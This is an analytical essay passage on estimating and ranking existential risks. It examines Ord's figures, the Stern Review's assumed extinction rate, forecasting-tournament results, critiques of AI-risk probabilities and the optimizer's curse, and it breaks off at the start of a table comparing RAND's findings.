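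Multiplying a group's median answers to two questions may not give its median answer to the combined question, as Beard, Rowe and Fox (2024) point out in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*. Suppose three experts put the chance of superhuman AI at 10, 50 and 90 percent, and the chance that it would then cause a catastrophe at 50, 2 and 20 percent. The medians are 50 and 20 percent, the same as Ord's two factors, and their product is 10 percent. But the experts' own estimates of the overall risk are 5, 1 and 18 percent, with a median of 5. Ord took his first factor from typical opinion and added his own second factor, so his result may not match a typical expert's estimate of the overall risk.

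### Averaging the published estimates

Beard and colleagues compiled 67 published claims about 13 kinds of hazard and released the list with their 2020 paper. Aird combined these with other estimates in a spreadsheet that anyone could add to, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge. A copy dated May 2020 converts eight estimates of the total risk to a common period of one century.

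| Estimate | Original form | Converted to a century |
|---|---|---|
| Rees, 2003 | 50% by 2100 | 51.1% |
| Wells, 2009 | 0.3 to 0.4% a year | 29.6% |
| Oxford conference, 2008 | 19% by 2100 | 20.5% |
| Simpson, 2016 | 0.2% a year | 18.1% |
| Ord, 2020 | 1 in 6 by 2120 | 17% |
| Leslie, 1996 | 30% or more in five centuries | 6.9% |
| Will MacAskill, 2019 or 2020 | 1% this century | 1.25% |
| Metaculus, a forecasting website, 2019 | 1% by 2100 | 1.25% |

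The estimates have a mean of 18.2 percent and a median of 17.6 percent, both close to Ord's figure, but this agreement means very little. Rees was estimating the end of our present civilisation, which might recover. Wells, Simpson and Leslie all relied to some extent on the controversial doomsday argument, which starts from the idea that we are unlikely to be among the very first humans and infers that there may not be a vast number still to come. The other four estimates average 10 percent, though two are near one in five or six and two are near one in a hundred.

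Counting how many estimators agree can also mislead because, as Aird warned, many of them had probably seen or discussed each other's numbers. If ten people each start from the same published figure and adjust it slightly, their agreement adds hardly any evidence for that figure.

Beard and colleagues found that 45 percent of their sources, including every source on AI, rested at least partly on opinion, without direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument. They also rated methods on a four-point scale from "very low" to "high", and their ratings of six of them show why opinion is so common.

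| Method | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty | Ease of use | Usefulness for policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple models and extrapolation from data | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Adapting large scientific models | High | High | Very low | High |
| One person's judgement | Low to medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Surveys of opinion | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Structured discussion among experts | Medium to high | Medium | Low | Medium |
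| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

The ratings are informal, but estimates based on data can also disagree. Beard and colleagues describe two calculations of the chance that research on modified flu viruses would start a pandemic. Both multiplied the chance of an infection in the laboratory by the chance that it would escape, but their results differed by a factor of more than ten million.

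Their main recommendation was to question experts more carefully. In the Delphi technique, for example, experts answer anonymously, read a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. David Manheim used a related approach when he asked infectious-disease specialists about a natural disease that kills a billion people. Many first rejected the idea outright. After he asked them for a fundamental reason why it couldn't happen and had them imagine what such a disease would be like, most gave usable and fairly similar answers, and only one still called it impossible. Even so, none would let him quote them, for fear of damaging their reputations. Experts who first answer zero may therefore be partly avoiding the subject.

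### How an assumption became an estimate

After Ord's, the best-known figure in this literature is probably the 9.5 percent chance of extinction within a century from the Stern Review, a 2006 British government report on the economics of climate change. Nicholas Stern and his team used an assumption about extinction to set a discount rate, which determines how much less a future benefit counts than the same benefit today. They did not set out to estimate the risk. They thought it wrong to give people's welfare less weight just because they will live later, but they did discount for the possibility that future people might not exist. To represent this, they assumed a 0.1 percent chance of extinction each year, which comes to 9.5 percent over a century.

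Beard explained the choice of 0.1 percent in a forum discussion, *Current Estimates for Likelihood of X-Risk*. A higher discount rate gives less weight to future climate damage, which weakens the case for acting now. Stern wanted to show that his case held even at the highest rate he could justify ethically. According to Beard, he took the highest extinction rate that readers would not find overly alarmist. About 0.8 percent of people in Britain die each year, so the assumption, taken literally, implies that human extinction accounts for more than a tenth of a person's near-term risk of death. Another contributor calculated that at a constant 0.1 percent a year, civilisation would have less than one chance in 20,000 of lasting another 10,000 years.

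*Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events* (2016), a risk-communication specialist's reply to a journalist, traces how the Stern Review's figure was later used. In 2016 the Global Priorities Project, a research group, wrote in a report on catastrophic risks that the Stern Review had "suggested" a 0.1 percent annual chance of extinction. On a separate page, in large type, the group called the number an "estimate" and added that, if it was correct, a typical person was over five times more likely to die in an extinction event than in a road accident. *The Atlantic* built an article around the comparison. Geier (2016), in *Don’t Worry About Car Crashes, You’re Just Going to Die*, repeated it in *Fortune* as fact, noting that an American has a 1 in 9,395 chance of dying in a car crash in any given year. The arithmetic is right, since an annual risk of 0.1 percent is about nine times as high, but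 only the car-crash figure came from counting deaths.

After a blogger pointed out the mistake, the Global Priorities Project published a correction and *The Atlantic* revised its article. The magazine's note explaining the change gave Stern's assumed probability as .01 a year, which is ten times too high.

The number stayed in use after the correction. The person who started the forum discussion two years later had been telling people that the risk of extinction by 2100 was about 10 percent. The four sources listed were the Oxford survey, the Stern Review, a magazine article that cited the Oxford survey, and the Global Priorities Project's report, which cited both the survey and the Stern Review. Apart from a 5 percent figure in the article that the poster couldn't trace, all four relied on one informal survey and one modelling assumption. The poster knew the Stern figure was an assumption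 and thought the evidence weak, but had found nothing better. One reader was shocked to learn that knowledgeable people put the risk so high, and concluded that effective altruists should work on nothing else.

Aird left Stern's figure out of his database because Stern had not meant it as an estimate, but Beard and colleagues list it beside Rees's as an individual opinion given without clear reasoning. Aird's choice seems better, since even an unexplained opinion shows what somebody believes, and Stern's figure doesn't.

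### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Forecasting tournaments can show whose judgement deserves trust. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, asked more than 2,000 people to predict world events and checked the results. Some, whom Tetlock called superforecasters, were consistently accurate and outperformed professional intelligence analysts, but their advantage shrank considerably on questions about events more than a year ahead.

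This approach is poorly suited to existential risk. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) write in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that feedback on accuracy comes slowly and that nobody knows which short-term events would be good proxies for the long-term outcome. If humanity did go extinct by 2100, nobody would be left to penalize forecasters who had given it a low probability.

The Forecasting Research Institute, where Karger is research director, tried to work around these problems in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports 169 participants, including 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. They worked in teams through four stages of forecasting and discussion, and wrote out their reasons. The institute paid bonuses for explanations that persuaded others and improved their forecasts.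 Since it couldn't reward accuracy about the year 2100, it also paid people for correctly predicting what other participants would forecast.

The institute summarised the results in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The median superforecaster gave a 9 percent chance of a catastrophe by 2100, meaning an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and a 1 percent chance of extinction. The median expert gave 20 percent and 6 percent. The experts' estimate was about twice as high for catastrophe but six times as high for extinction, so they also seem to have thought a catastrophe more likely to kill everyone.

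The groups disagreed most about AI. The median superforecaster put the chance that it would cause extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent, and the median AI expert put it at 3 percent. For nuclear war, the figures were 0.074 and 0.55 percent. The next table compares the superforecasters' answers with Ord's and those from Oxford.

| Danger | Ord, existential catastrophe by 2120 | Oxford survey, extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters, extinction by 2100 |
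|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 5% | 0.38% |
| Engineered pandemics | 3.3% | 2% | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 1% | 0.074% |
| Any source | 17% | 19% | 1% |

Ord estimated the risk of a wider range of outcomes over a longer period. The longer period explains little of the gap, because if his one in six risk were spread evenly over that period, the risk through 2100 would still be about 13 percent. His broader definition may explain more, especially for AI, since people could lose control of their future but survive. But it can't easily explain the gap for pandemics, where his figure is more than 300 times the superforecasters'.

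The superforecasters also rank the dangers differently from Ord. Both put AI first among these three, but Ord puts the risk from engineered pandemics at 33 times that from nuclear war, while the superforecasters put the risk from nuclear war at seven times that from engineered pandemics. One contributor to the forum discussion had read the participants' reasoning on nuclear war and thought they had considered the right things but still arrived at too high a number.

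Participants who gave high risk estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war. This supports the suspicion that Ord's estimates would err in the same direction. Each estimate may partly reflect a person's general sense of how fragile the world is. If so, Ord's eleven estimates provide much less evidence than eleven independent ones would.

### Why so few people changed their minds

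The organisers had hoped that months of argument would bring the groups closer together, but few people changed their minds, even among the most active and with money at stake. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, thought this fit poorly with the idea that participants were carefully weighing faint clues about the distant future. They thought it more likely that people were looking for evidence to confirm what they already believed, and did so more freely when no result would soon prove them wrong. As evidence, they report that the people most worried about AI made unusually extreme long-run forecasts but not short-run ones, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

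The second finding does suggest a bias, but the first can be explained without one. Someone who believes that AI will become dangerous only once it surpasses human abilities should make ordinary forecasts for the next few years and alarming ones for later decades. The two camps could therefore agree on every forecast that can be checked soon and still disagree about extinction.

In the forum comments, participants gave more mundane reasons for the failure to agree. Teams of about a dozen mostly anonymous people discussed the forecasts in written threads. One participant had spent 90 minutes on a single initial forecast, then waited more than a week for feedback and no longer remembered the details well. Others thought that dividing people into superforecasters and experts encouraged loyalty to a side. About half the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters. The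 failure to agree is therefore weaker evidence of stubbornness than it would be if the two sides had talked face to face for those months.

About 42 percent of the experts had attended a meetup for effective altruists, a community in which existential risk is a central concern, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. The experts' median is therefore probably higher than it would be for a random sample of specialists. But excluding people who had attended a meetup would remove many of those who have studied the question longest.

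The format of the question may also have affected the estimates. In a separate survey of the public, the institute found that asking for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of percentages lowered the estimated risk of extinction by a factor of about a million. A member of its staff expected a much smaller effect among the tournament's participants, who had more practice with probabilities or had already formed a view. This is plausible, but even a factor of a thousand would be far larger than the gap between the two groups.

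### Checking the forecasts in 2025

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the tournament's predictions with what happened on the 38 of its 172 questions whose outcomes were known by the middle of 2025. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a small gap that chance could explain. Educated members of the public did far worse.

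Individually, skilled forecasters did no better than a rule that predicted no change or one that continued the current trend. Many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly, and these rules do well on both. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. This is a good reason to prefer a group's median to one person's number, at least for short-range questions, and it applies to Ord as much as to anyone in the tournament.

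Both groups underestimated progress in AI. On three standard tests for language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, AI did much better than most of them expected. The table shows the probability each group had given to these results.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
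| MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the 2025 olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts had given each of the four outcomes two to four times the probability that the superforecasters had. If the results were independent, together they would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. They are not independent, because one general advance could produce all four, so the ratio should be lower, but it is unlikely to be below the 4 to 1 from the olympiad result alone.

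The experts' greater accuracy on AI does not establish that they understand technology better. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, and the experts were further off. For 2024, the experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts also expected machines to remove 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, about twice the superforecasters' figure and sixty times the actual amount. They seem to have expected faster change everywhere, which made their AI forecasts more accurate.

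These results bear mainly on the first of Ord's two factors, the chance that AI surpasses humanity this century. Someone who had accepted the superforecasters' view of AI progress should now raise their estimate of that chance. The results are much weaker evidence about whether humanity would then lose control, because someone who is badly wrong about how quickly AI will learn mathematics could still be right that people will keep it in check.

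### What the missing correlation means

The institute also checked whether forecasters' accuracy on the 38 questions correlated with their beliefs about existential risk. For every long-run risk in the comparison, the correlation was close to zero and could easily have arisen by chance. If the most accurate forecasters had given consistently lower or higher estimates, that would have been a reason to give their estimates more weight.

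This removes a common reason for preferring the superforecasters' 0.38 percent for AI to the experts' 3 percent, which is that superforecasters have a proven record. In this tournament their record was no better than the experts', and across the whole group, participants with better records did not tend to give lower estimates. The scores don't support the higher figure either.

The result is much weaker evidence that forecasting skill has no bearing on long-run questions. With 169 people, a true correlation smaller than about 0.15 would be hard to tell from chance. Accuracy on 38 questions is a rough measure of skill, especially when nearly everyone thought the same answer likely on many of them, and a rough measure makes any real link look weaker than it is. The score also mixes subjects, and someone who predicted the price of hydrogen well may have no special insight into engineered pathogens.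 Finally, everyone in the tournament was already fairly skilled, so the comparison could miss a difference that would show up in a wider population.

The missing correlation also doesn't make every estimate equally credible, since a person might still judge the forecasts by the quality of the arguments behind them. The other evidence is mixed. Participants who were best at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates of every risk, but knowing what others think is not the same as knowing what will happen. One forum contributor noticed that a few groups that had done extremely well in another forecasting contest gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster, but acknowledged that the sample was tiny and that the groups had been chosen after the fact.

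More evidence will come in 2030, when the next set of questions resolves. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work) exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and the experts 9 percent. The institute has also announced a longitudinal panel that will repeatedly ask experts about AI progress. Unlike a single survey, this could show whether people who were surprised in 2025 also change their long-run forecasts.

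Some people who have considered these group forecasts still prefer individual judgement. *Is it so much to ask*, a forum post on the lack of a reliable combined forecast, expresses more confidence in Ord's estimates than in any forecasting platform or expert survey. It nevertheless differs from Ord on AI, the largest risk in his table. The post's own estimates, which the writer endorsed only weakly, are 50 percent for AI by 2100 and about 5 percent for everything else combined.

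### Ord's update without numbers

When Ord returned to the subject in February 2024, he did not give new numbers for his table. He said that the risk from climate change was down, the risk from nuclear war was up, and the changes for pandemics and AI were mixed, with no clear direction overall. He explained that he had rounded the original figures, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and that none of the risks had changed by that much.

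His reasons still suggest that the changes could be substantial. For nuclear war, both factors in his original calculation had worsened. The invasion of Ukraine made a full-scale war more likely, and he now expected arsenals to grow, perhaps by a lot, which would make such a war more dangerous. If each factor had risen by half, the risk would have more than doubled, from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 440, but under his rounding rule the table would still show 1 in 1,000.

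On pandemics, he thought language models could help more people learn how to make and release dangerous pathogens. He weighed this against new defences that work on unfamiliar diseases, such as sequencing all the genetic material in waste water to spot outbreaks early, and cleaning indoor air with filters or ultraviolet light. On AI, he was encouraged that governments had begun to treat extinction as a serious possibility. In late 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on AI safety at a British summit, and Britain and the United States each set up an institute to study the subject.

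His decision not to publish new figures was consistent with how rough the old ones were, but it also makes his judgement harder to check. His estimate for AI could have doubled or halved since 2020 and still round to one in ten, and readers would have no way to know.

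## Whether judged probabilities can rank the risks

Informed people can give probabilities for the same danger that differ by a factor of several hundred. Numbers this uncertain may not be fit to publish, or to use for ranking one danger above another.

### The case for writing numbers down

Ord published his table because he thought vague words would mislead people more than rough numbers would. A reader told only that a risk is "serious" could take that to mean a chance of one in a million or one in ten, and a sensible government would treat those risks differently.

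Numbers also show how much a disagreement matters. In *The Precipice*, Ord imagines a reader who puts the existential risk from AI at one in a hundred instead of his one in ten. He thinks the two views are not far apart, because little evidence would be needed to move a person from one figure to the other. In odds, one in ten is 1 to 9 and one in a hundred is 1 to 99, so the reader would move to Ord's figure after seeing evidence eleven times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one. Ord adds that a risk of either size would be a key global priority, so the two could agree about what to do.

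Molly Hickman, who works for the forecasting website Metaculus, defended the use of such probabilities in policy in 2024. She argued that everyone makes claims about the future anyway, and that people who attach numbers to them communicate more and can be held to account later. In her example, two people revise their estimates of existential risk from AI after the same event, and the sizes of the changes show how differently they expected the world to go. One starts at one in a million and the other at 10 percent. An AI-assisted cyberattack then shuts down the American power grid for a day. The first person, who had given such an attack a 1 percent chance, raises the estimate of existential risk to one in a thousand. The second, who had given it an 80 percent chance, moves only to 10.2 percent.

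The first person's estimates in this example are also inconsistent. A 1 percent chance of moving to one in a thousand already contributes one in 100,000 to their risk, ten times their starting estimate. They must either start higher or move to no more than one in ten thousand after the attack. The second person is consistent, provided their estimate would fall to 9.2 percent if no attack came. If the first person had said only that the risk was tiny but that an attack would be worrying, nobody could have found the error.

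Hickman's evidence that forecasts can help with unusual events comes from Ukraine. In December 2021 Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. The forecasters' combined estimate was 34 percent on 15 December, 45 percent on 28 January and 70 percent on 11 February, and the invasion began on 24 February. Two well-known outlets had run articles predicting that Russia wouldn't invade. This is good evidence that a group can turn scattered news into a useful number when the event is weeks away and history contains many invasions, but it is weak evidence about forecasts of extinction.

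### Why AI estimates may be unfit for policy

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, made the best-known case against relying on such estimates. They accept that people can assign probabilities to unique events, but they object to governments acting on those probabilities. They argue that a state that restricts people's freedom, for example by limiting the release of open AI models, owes those people an explanation, and a number alone is not an explanation. If they announced an 80 percent chance that aliens would land within ten years, nobody would believe it without asking for their evidence.

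Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster of AI risk cannot persuade a sceptic with past cases, a theory, or a record of good judgement.

Car insurers can estimate a driver's risk well from the accidents of similar drivers. Those drivers are the reference class, and choosing a different class might change the estimate by 20 percent. Choosing a class is harder for political events. A forecaster asked in 2015 whether Greece would leave the euro could have used failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced currency conversions. For extinction caused by AI, people have used the extinction of animals, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these is evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

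They are right, but the problem is one of degree, as they say themselves. Governments often have to act with poor reference classes, as they do when they plan for nuclear war. Hickman cites the nuclear policy expert James Acton, who compared forecasting the use of nuclear weapons to predicting a modern American presidential election from only the results before 1804, when the electoral system changed.

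A large reference class doesn't guarantee a good estimate either. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal uses a record of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years. Deaths per attack follow a clear statistical curve across three orders of magnitude. Extending the curve by seven more orders of magnitude, to the whole human population, gives a 3 in a billion chance that a terrorist attack will cause extinction in the next 50 years. He advises against taking this estimate seriously, because a slight bend in the curve could make it a thousand times lower. The data are excellent, but the attacks they record killed too few people to support an estimate of extinction risk.

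A reliable theory can fill such a gap. Astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics well enough to calculate how often larger objects strike and how much energy an impact would need to darken the sky. No comparable theory exists for AI. Some researchers have estimated the computing power that human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain, but Narayanan and Kapoor consider the assumptions far shakier than those about asteroids. The comparison with the brain also doesn't help estimate whether people would stay in control, the less certain of Ord's two factors.

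Breaking an estimate into steps does not supply the missing theory. In 2015 the election analyst Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination. He had divided the contest into six stages and given Trump a 50 percent chance of surviving each, which multiplies to 1.6 percent. As titotal explains, Silver's likely mistake was to treat the stages as unrelated, when a candidate who survives one is more likely to survive the next. Ord's estimate for AI avoids this error because it has two steps and the second is conditional on the first, but its accuracy still depends on two judgements.

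### Whether a track record can help

Without past cases or a theory, a forecaster can only ask for trust on the strength of earlier successes. One reason Narayanan and Kapoor give for refusing that trust is that skill at one kind of forecast may not carry over to another. If someone with an excellent record of predicting elections announced that aliens were about to land, the record would not make the claim credible.

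Narayanan and Kapoor's other reason is mathematical. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who both know the true probability of every event. F reports it exactly. G does the same but never goes below 1 percent, so G reports a one-in-a-million danger as one in a hundred. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between zero and one, G is wrong about only one event in a hundred, and then by less than one percentage point. They calculate that F would need around a hundred million forecasts to have a 95 percent chance of a better score than G under the logarithmic rule, which scores a forecaster by the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Under the Brier score, which squares the gap between forecast and outcome, F would need around a trillion. They conclude that nobody could detect a habit of exaggerating rare dangers.

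That conclusion is too strong. The totals are so large partly because F and G answer different sets of questions, so chance differences between the sets obscure the difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough under either rule, or about a thousand if all of them concerned events with a true probability below 1 percent. Gross exaggeration takes even fewer questions to detect. Among 300 independent events that each have a 1 percent chance, about three should happen, and the chance that none will is only 5 percent. A forecaster who gives 1 percent to one-in-a-million events would therefore look badly calibrated after a few hundred questions, provided the organiser asked about rare events. Telling one in 10,000 from one in a million would take tens of thousands of questions.

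The first reason is harder to answer. A forecaster might judge rare floods and bank failures perfectly and still have no insight into AI. Narayanan and Kapoor thought that if anyone deserved trust, it was trained forecasters rather than AI experts, since research in other fields had found forecasters more accurate. But the two groups scored almost equally in the tournament's 2025 results, which has weakened the case for preferring forecasters.

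Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring rules push estimates up. The logarithmic rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens. It rewards people for reporting the mean of the values they consider possible. If a person thinks a risk is equally likely to be 10, 1, 0.1 or 0.01 percent, the mean is about 2.8 percent, which is higher than three of the four values. But for someone with those beliefs, 2.8 percent is the probability of the event and the right number to use in a decision.

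### What unreliable estimates imply

Narayanan and Kapoor give several reasons to think that published estimates of AI risk are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to work on it, and some people concerned with AI safety give a high number partly to show commitment to the cause. Some forecasters are also effective altruists. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that there are reasons for underestimates too, but leave them out. They think people who want to restrict others' freedom because of a high estimate have to defend it, and that their opponents don't carry an equal burden.

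This is a reasonable principle about who owes an explanation to whom, but it doesn't make the risk smaller. A reader commented under the essay that uncertainty applies to both sides of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk, and promised to argue for this in a later essay. That claim also concerns the size and direction of an unprecedented risk, and it has no better reference class than the estimates they reject. Hickman asked how much they thought the risk would increase, and which range of estimates their preferred policies were meant to fit.

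Knowing little about a risk is no reason to give it a middling probability either. titotal describes a man with little knowledge of volcanoes who is asked for the chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years. He thinks it would be arrogant to rule one out, so he answers 5 percent. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, which makes his answer about 700 times too high. If nobody can estimate AI risk well, both 10 percent and 0.01 percent remain possible, and neither is the default.

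Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that a policymaker needs to know how much an action would change the risk. For asteroids, one can estimate the chance of an impact if nobody intervenes, and then estimate how much a deflection programme would reduce it. AI has no such baseline, because companies work on making their systems controllable as part of making useful products. A government could not decide which law to pass from the probability of catastrophe alone, even if that probability were perfectly accurate.

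Narayanan and Kapoor have since set out a broader position that doesn't rely on any probability of extinction. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compared AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society without becoming something like a separate species. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research, but they expect the pace of human and organisational change to limit how fast it transforms society. Making AI systems pursue the right goals is only one of the defences they favour, and they call society's resilience the most neglected.

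They also plan to test regularly whether AI agents can do open-ended research, to get early warning of AI's effects. In the first results, the agents could not, and expert reviewers rejected their papers. Hickman also thought that much of the value of forecasting existential risk lay in identifying the precursors of a catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor had already endorsed forecasts of AI milestones in their 2024 essay, arguing that milestones are not unique or rare events, so a forecaster's record on them counts as evidence.

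### The optimizer's curse

The objections so far concern each estimate by itself, but ranking them creates a further problem, the optimizer's curse. When people rank uncertain estimates, the top one is probably too high, because a large upward error may have put it there.

titotal (2026), in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, illustrates this with two threats. Threat A has a true risk of 0.25 percent and threat B a true risk of 1 percent. An evaluator gets B nearly right, at 1.1 percent, but overestimates A eightfold, at 2 percent. A now ranks first, although B is four times as dangerous.

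The curse applies even if estimates don't generally tend to be too high. Suppose two dangers each carry a true risk of 1 percent, and each estimate is equally likely to be ten times too high or ten times too low. Both estimates will be too low a quarter of the time, so the larger one will be too high in three cases out of four. With eleven such dangers, the largest estimate would be too high in 2,047 cases out of 2,048.

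To see how large the effect might be for existential risk, titotal simulated an evaluator who ranks 100 threats. He drew their true risks from a power law with a minimum of one in ten million and an exponent of 2, which means that threats above any given level become ten times rarer each time that level rises tenfold. He then multiplied each true risk by a random error with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, which he based on how widely experts disagree. About two-thirds of the estimates therefore fell within a factor of 100 of the truth.

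In one run, the top threat appeared to have a 6.64 percent risk, but its true risk was 0.00002 percent, or one in five million. Over several thousand runs, the median overestimate of the top threat's risk was about 60,000-fold. Dividing Ord's estimate for AI by 60,000 would give 1 in 600,000, close to his figure for asteroids and comets.

titotal then changed the settings one at a time:

| Setting | Original value | New value | Median overestimate of the top threat |
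|---|---|---|---|
| Number of threats | 100 | 10 | About 1,000-fold |
| Number of threats | 100 | 1,000 | About a million-fold |
| Typical error | Two orders of magnitude | One order | About 100 times smaller than before |
| Typical error | Two orders of magnitude | Three orders | About 100 times larger than before |
| Exponent of the power law | 2 | 1.5 | Noticeably smaller |
| Exponent of the power law | 2 | 4 | Little change |
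| General bias | None | Every threat underestimated 1,000-fold on average | Still about tenfold |

The curse disappeared only when the settings combined few threats, smaller errors, a much flatter distribution of true risks and a strong bias towards optimism. Ord's table has only eleven rows, but titotal thinks 100 is a fairer count of the threats. He includes threats that someone briefly considered and dismissed, since a different error could have put them on the list.

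In another test, titotal drew the true risks of 100 threats from the same distribution. He gave the estimates for 50 "grounded" threats a typical error of one order of magnitude, and those for 50 "speculative" threats an error of two. In the median case, the top speculative threat looked 175 times as dangerous as the top grounded one but was actually about a quarter as dangerous. Ord puts the risk from AI at 100 times that from nuclear war, a smaller gap than the false one in the simulation. titotal does not conclude that nuclear war should rank higher, because that depends on how much more certain Ord is about one estimate than the other.

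### What the simulation assumes

The result depends heavily on the true distribution of existential risks, which is unknown. titotal chose a power law because earthquakes, wars, terrorist attacks and many other dangers roughly follow one. He concedes that those power laws describe large and small events of a single kind, while his argument compares different kinds of danger. He says this is the most likely flaw in his argument.

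With his settings, the chance that any of the 100 threats truly exceeds 1 percent is only about one in a thousand. So an AI risk of 10 percent is almost impossible in the simulated world, even before the evaluator makes any error. titotal's claim that the smallest risk, one in ten million, doesn't affect the size of the overestimate holds only while the estimates stay well below 100 percent. If the smallest true risk were 1 in 10,000, no estimate could be more than 10,000 times too high, since a probability cannot exceed one.

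A commenter on the post, dan.pandori, objected that the model's true risks covered too narrow a range and its errors too wide a one, and that these choices fully explained the result. In reply, titotal reran the model with an exponent of 1.5 and a typical error of one and a half orders of magnitude. The true risks spanned seven orders of magnitude in an example run, and the median overestimate over many runs was still more than 100-fold. If Ord's estimate for AI were too high by a factor of 100, the corrected risk would be level with his estimate for nuclear war. But the headline figure of 60,000 deserves little confidence, since the new assumptions reduced it to roughly 100.

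titotal compares his correction to an auction, where a careful bidder offers less than they think the object is worth because the winner is usually the person who overvalued it most. The analogy is imperfect. Losing bids are other people's estimates of the same object, so winning is bad news about its value. A low estimate for asteroids is not an estimate of AI. Someone who already knew how true risks were distributed, and how reliable each estimate was, would adjust every estimate separately, and learning that one of them came first would add nothing.

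The correction therefore depends on knowing what existential risks are usually like. A second commenter, Jim Buhler, illustrated this with charities. Evaluators have studied many health programmes and know that few are extremely effective, so they can discount a surprising result. Nobody has a comparable set of existential risks. The lack of a reference class is again a problem, as much for someone who wants to lower an estimate as for the person who made it.

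The simulation also treats errors as independent, which they probably aren't. People in the tournament who gave high estimates for AI tended to give high ones for other dangers too. In earlier work, titotal found that correlated errors weaken the curse. For example, someone who exaggerates every danger tenfold still ranks them in the right order.

Different groups keep putting the same few dangers near the top, whereas in repeated runs of the model a different danger usually comes first. titotal argues that the groups agree because they are closely connected and have copied one another's early mistakes. He mentions Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, who in 1999 thought the greatest threat was a war fought with nanotechnology and expected it by 2015. Yudkowsky turned to AI a few years later. Nanotechnology was still level with AI in the 2008 Oxford survey but had fallen far behind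 by the time of Ord's table, so it looks like a real case of a speculative danger that rose to the top and then sank.

Another commenter, Jack_S, argued that AI is different because several people identified the danger independently, often long before anyone ranked it, and the estimates have since been tested against new evidence. The model does not include such learning. He also found it implausible that scientists with separate backgrounds had all absorbed the same early error. Both accounts may be partly true, since a person can be persuaded by good arguments and still take their estimate from someone else.

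Estimators may also have already corrected for the curse. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, once cut its estimate for a deworming programme by a factor of about eight because the evidence came largely from one trial. titotal found no similar adjustment in work on existential risk. He accepted that some people may lower a first guess of 20 percent to 5 percent out of modesty, but doubted that they would lower it by the right amount.

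A commenter called MaxReith noted that when all the estimates are equally unreliable, the risk with the highest estimate is still the best pick on average, although its true probability is probably far lower than estimated. When some estimates are much less reliable than others, a risk with a lower but better supported estimate may be the better choice.

### How much error a ranking can bear

A ranking can be right even if the estimates are inaccurate, provided the gaps between them are large enough. The next table gives the chance that the danger with the higher estimate in Ord's table is actually the greater one. It assumes that the errors are independent and equally large for both dangers, and that nothing else is known about the true risks. A "typical" error is one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale.

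| Comparison | Ratio of Ord's estimates | Typical error: factor of 3 | Factor of 10 | Factor of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI above engineered pandemics | 3 | 76% | 63% | 57% |
| Engineered pandemics above nuclear war | 33 | 99% | 86% | 70% |
| AI above nuclear war | 100 | 99.9% | 92% | 76% |

If Ord's own factor of three is a fair measure of his errors, AI and engineered pandemics both rank well above nuclear war, but the order of the first two is uncertain. With titotal's factor of 100, AI is only slightly more likely than not to rank above engineered pandemics. The order of two risks is more reliable than the table suggests if their estimates share the same errors, and less reliable if a bias affects only one of them.

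### Ranking without a single number

In 2022 the United States Congress ordered a study of global catastrophic and existential risks over the next 30 years, which the research organisation RAND carried out. The resulting report, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* by Willis, Anu Narayanan and colleagues (2024), avoids ranking the risks by probability. The next table shows its findings on likelihood beside Ord's estimates.

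| Danger | Likelihood in the RAND study | Evidence, as RAND judged it | Ord's existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|
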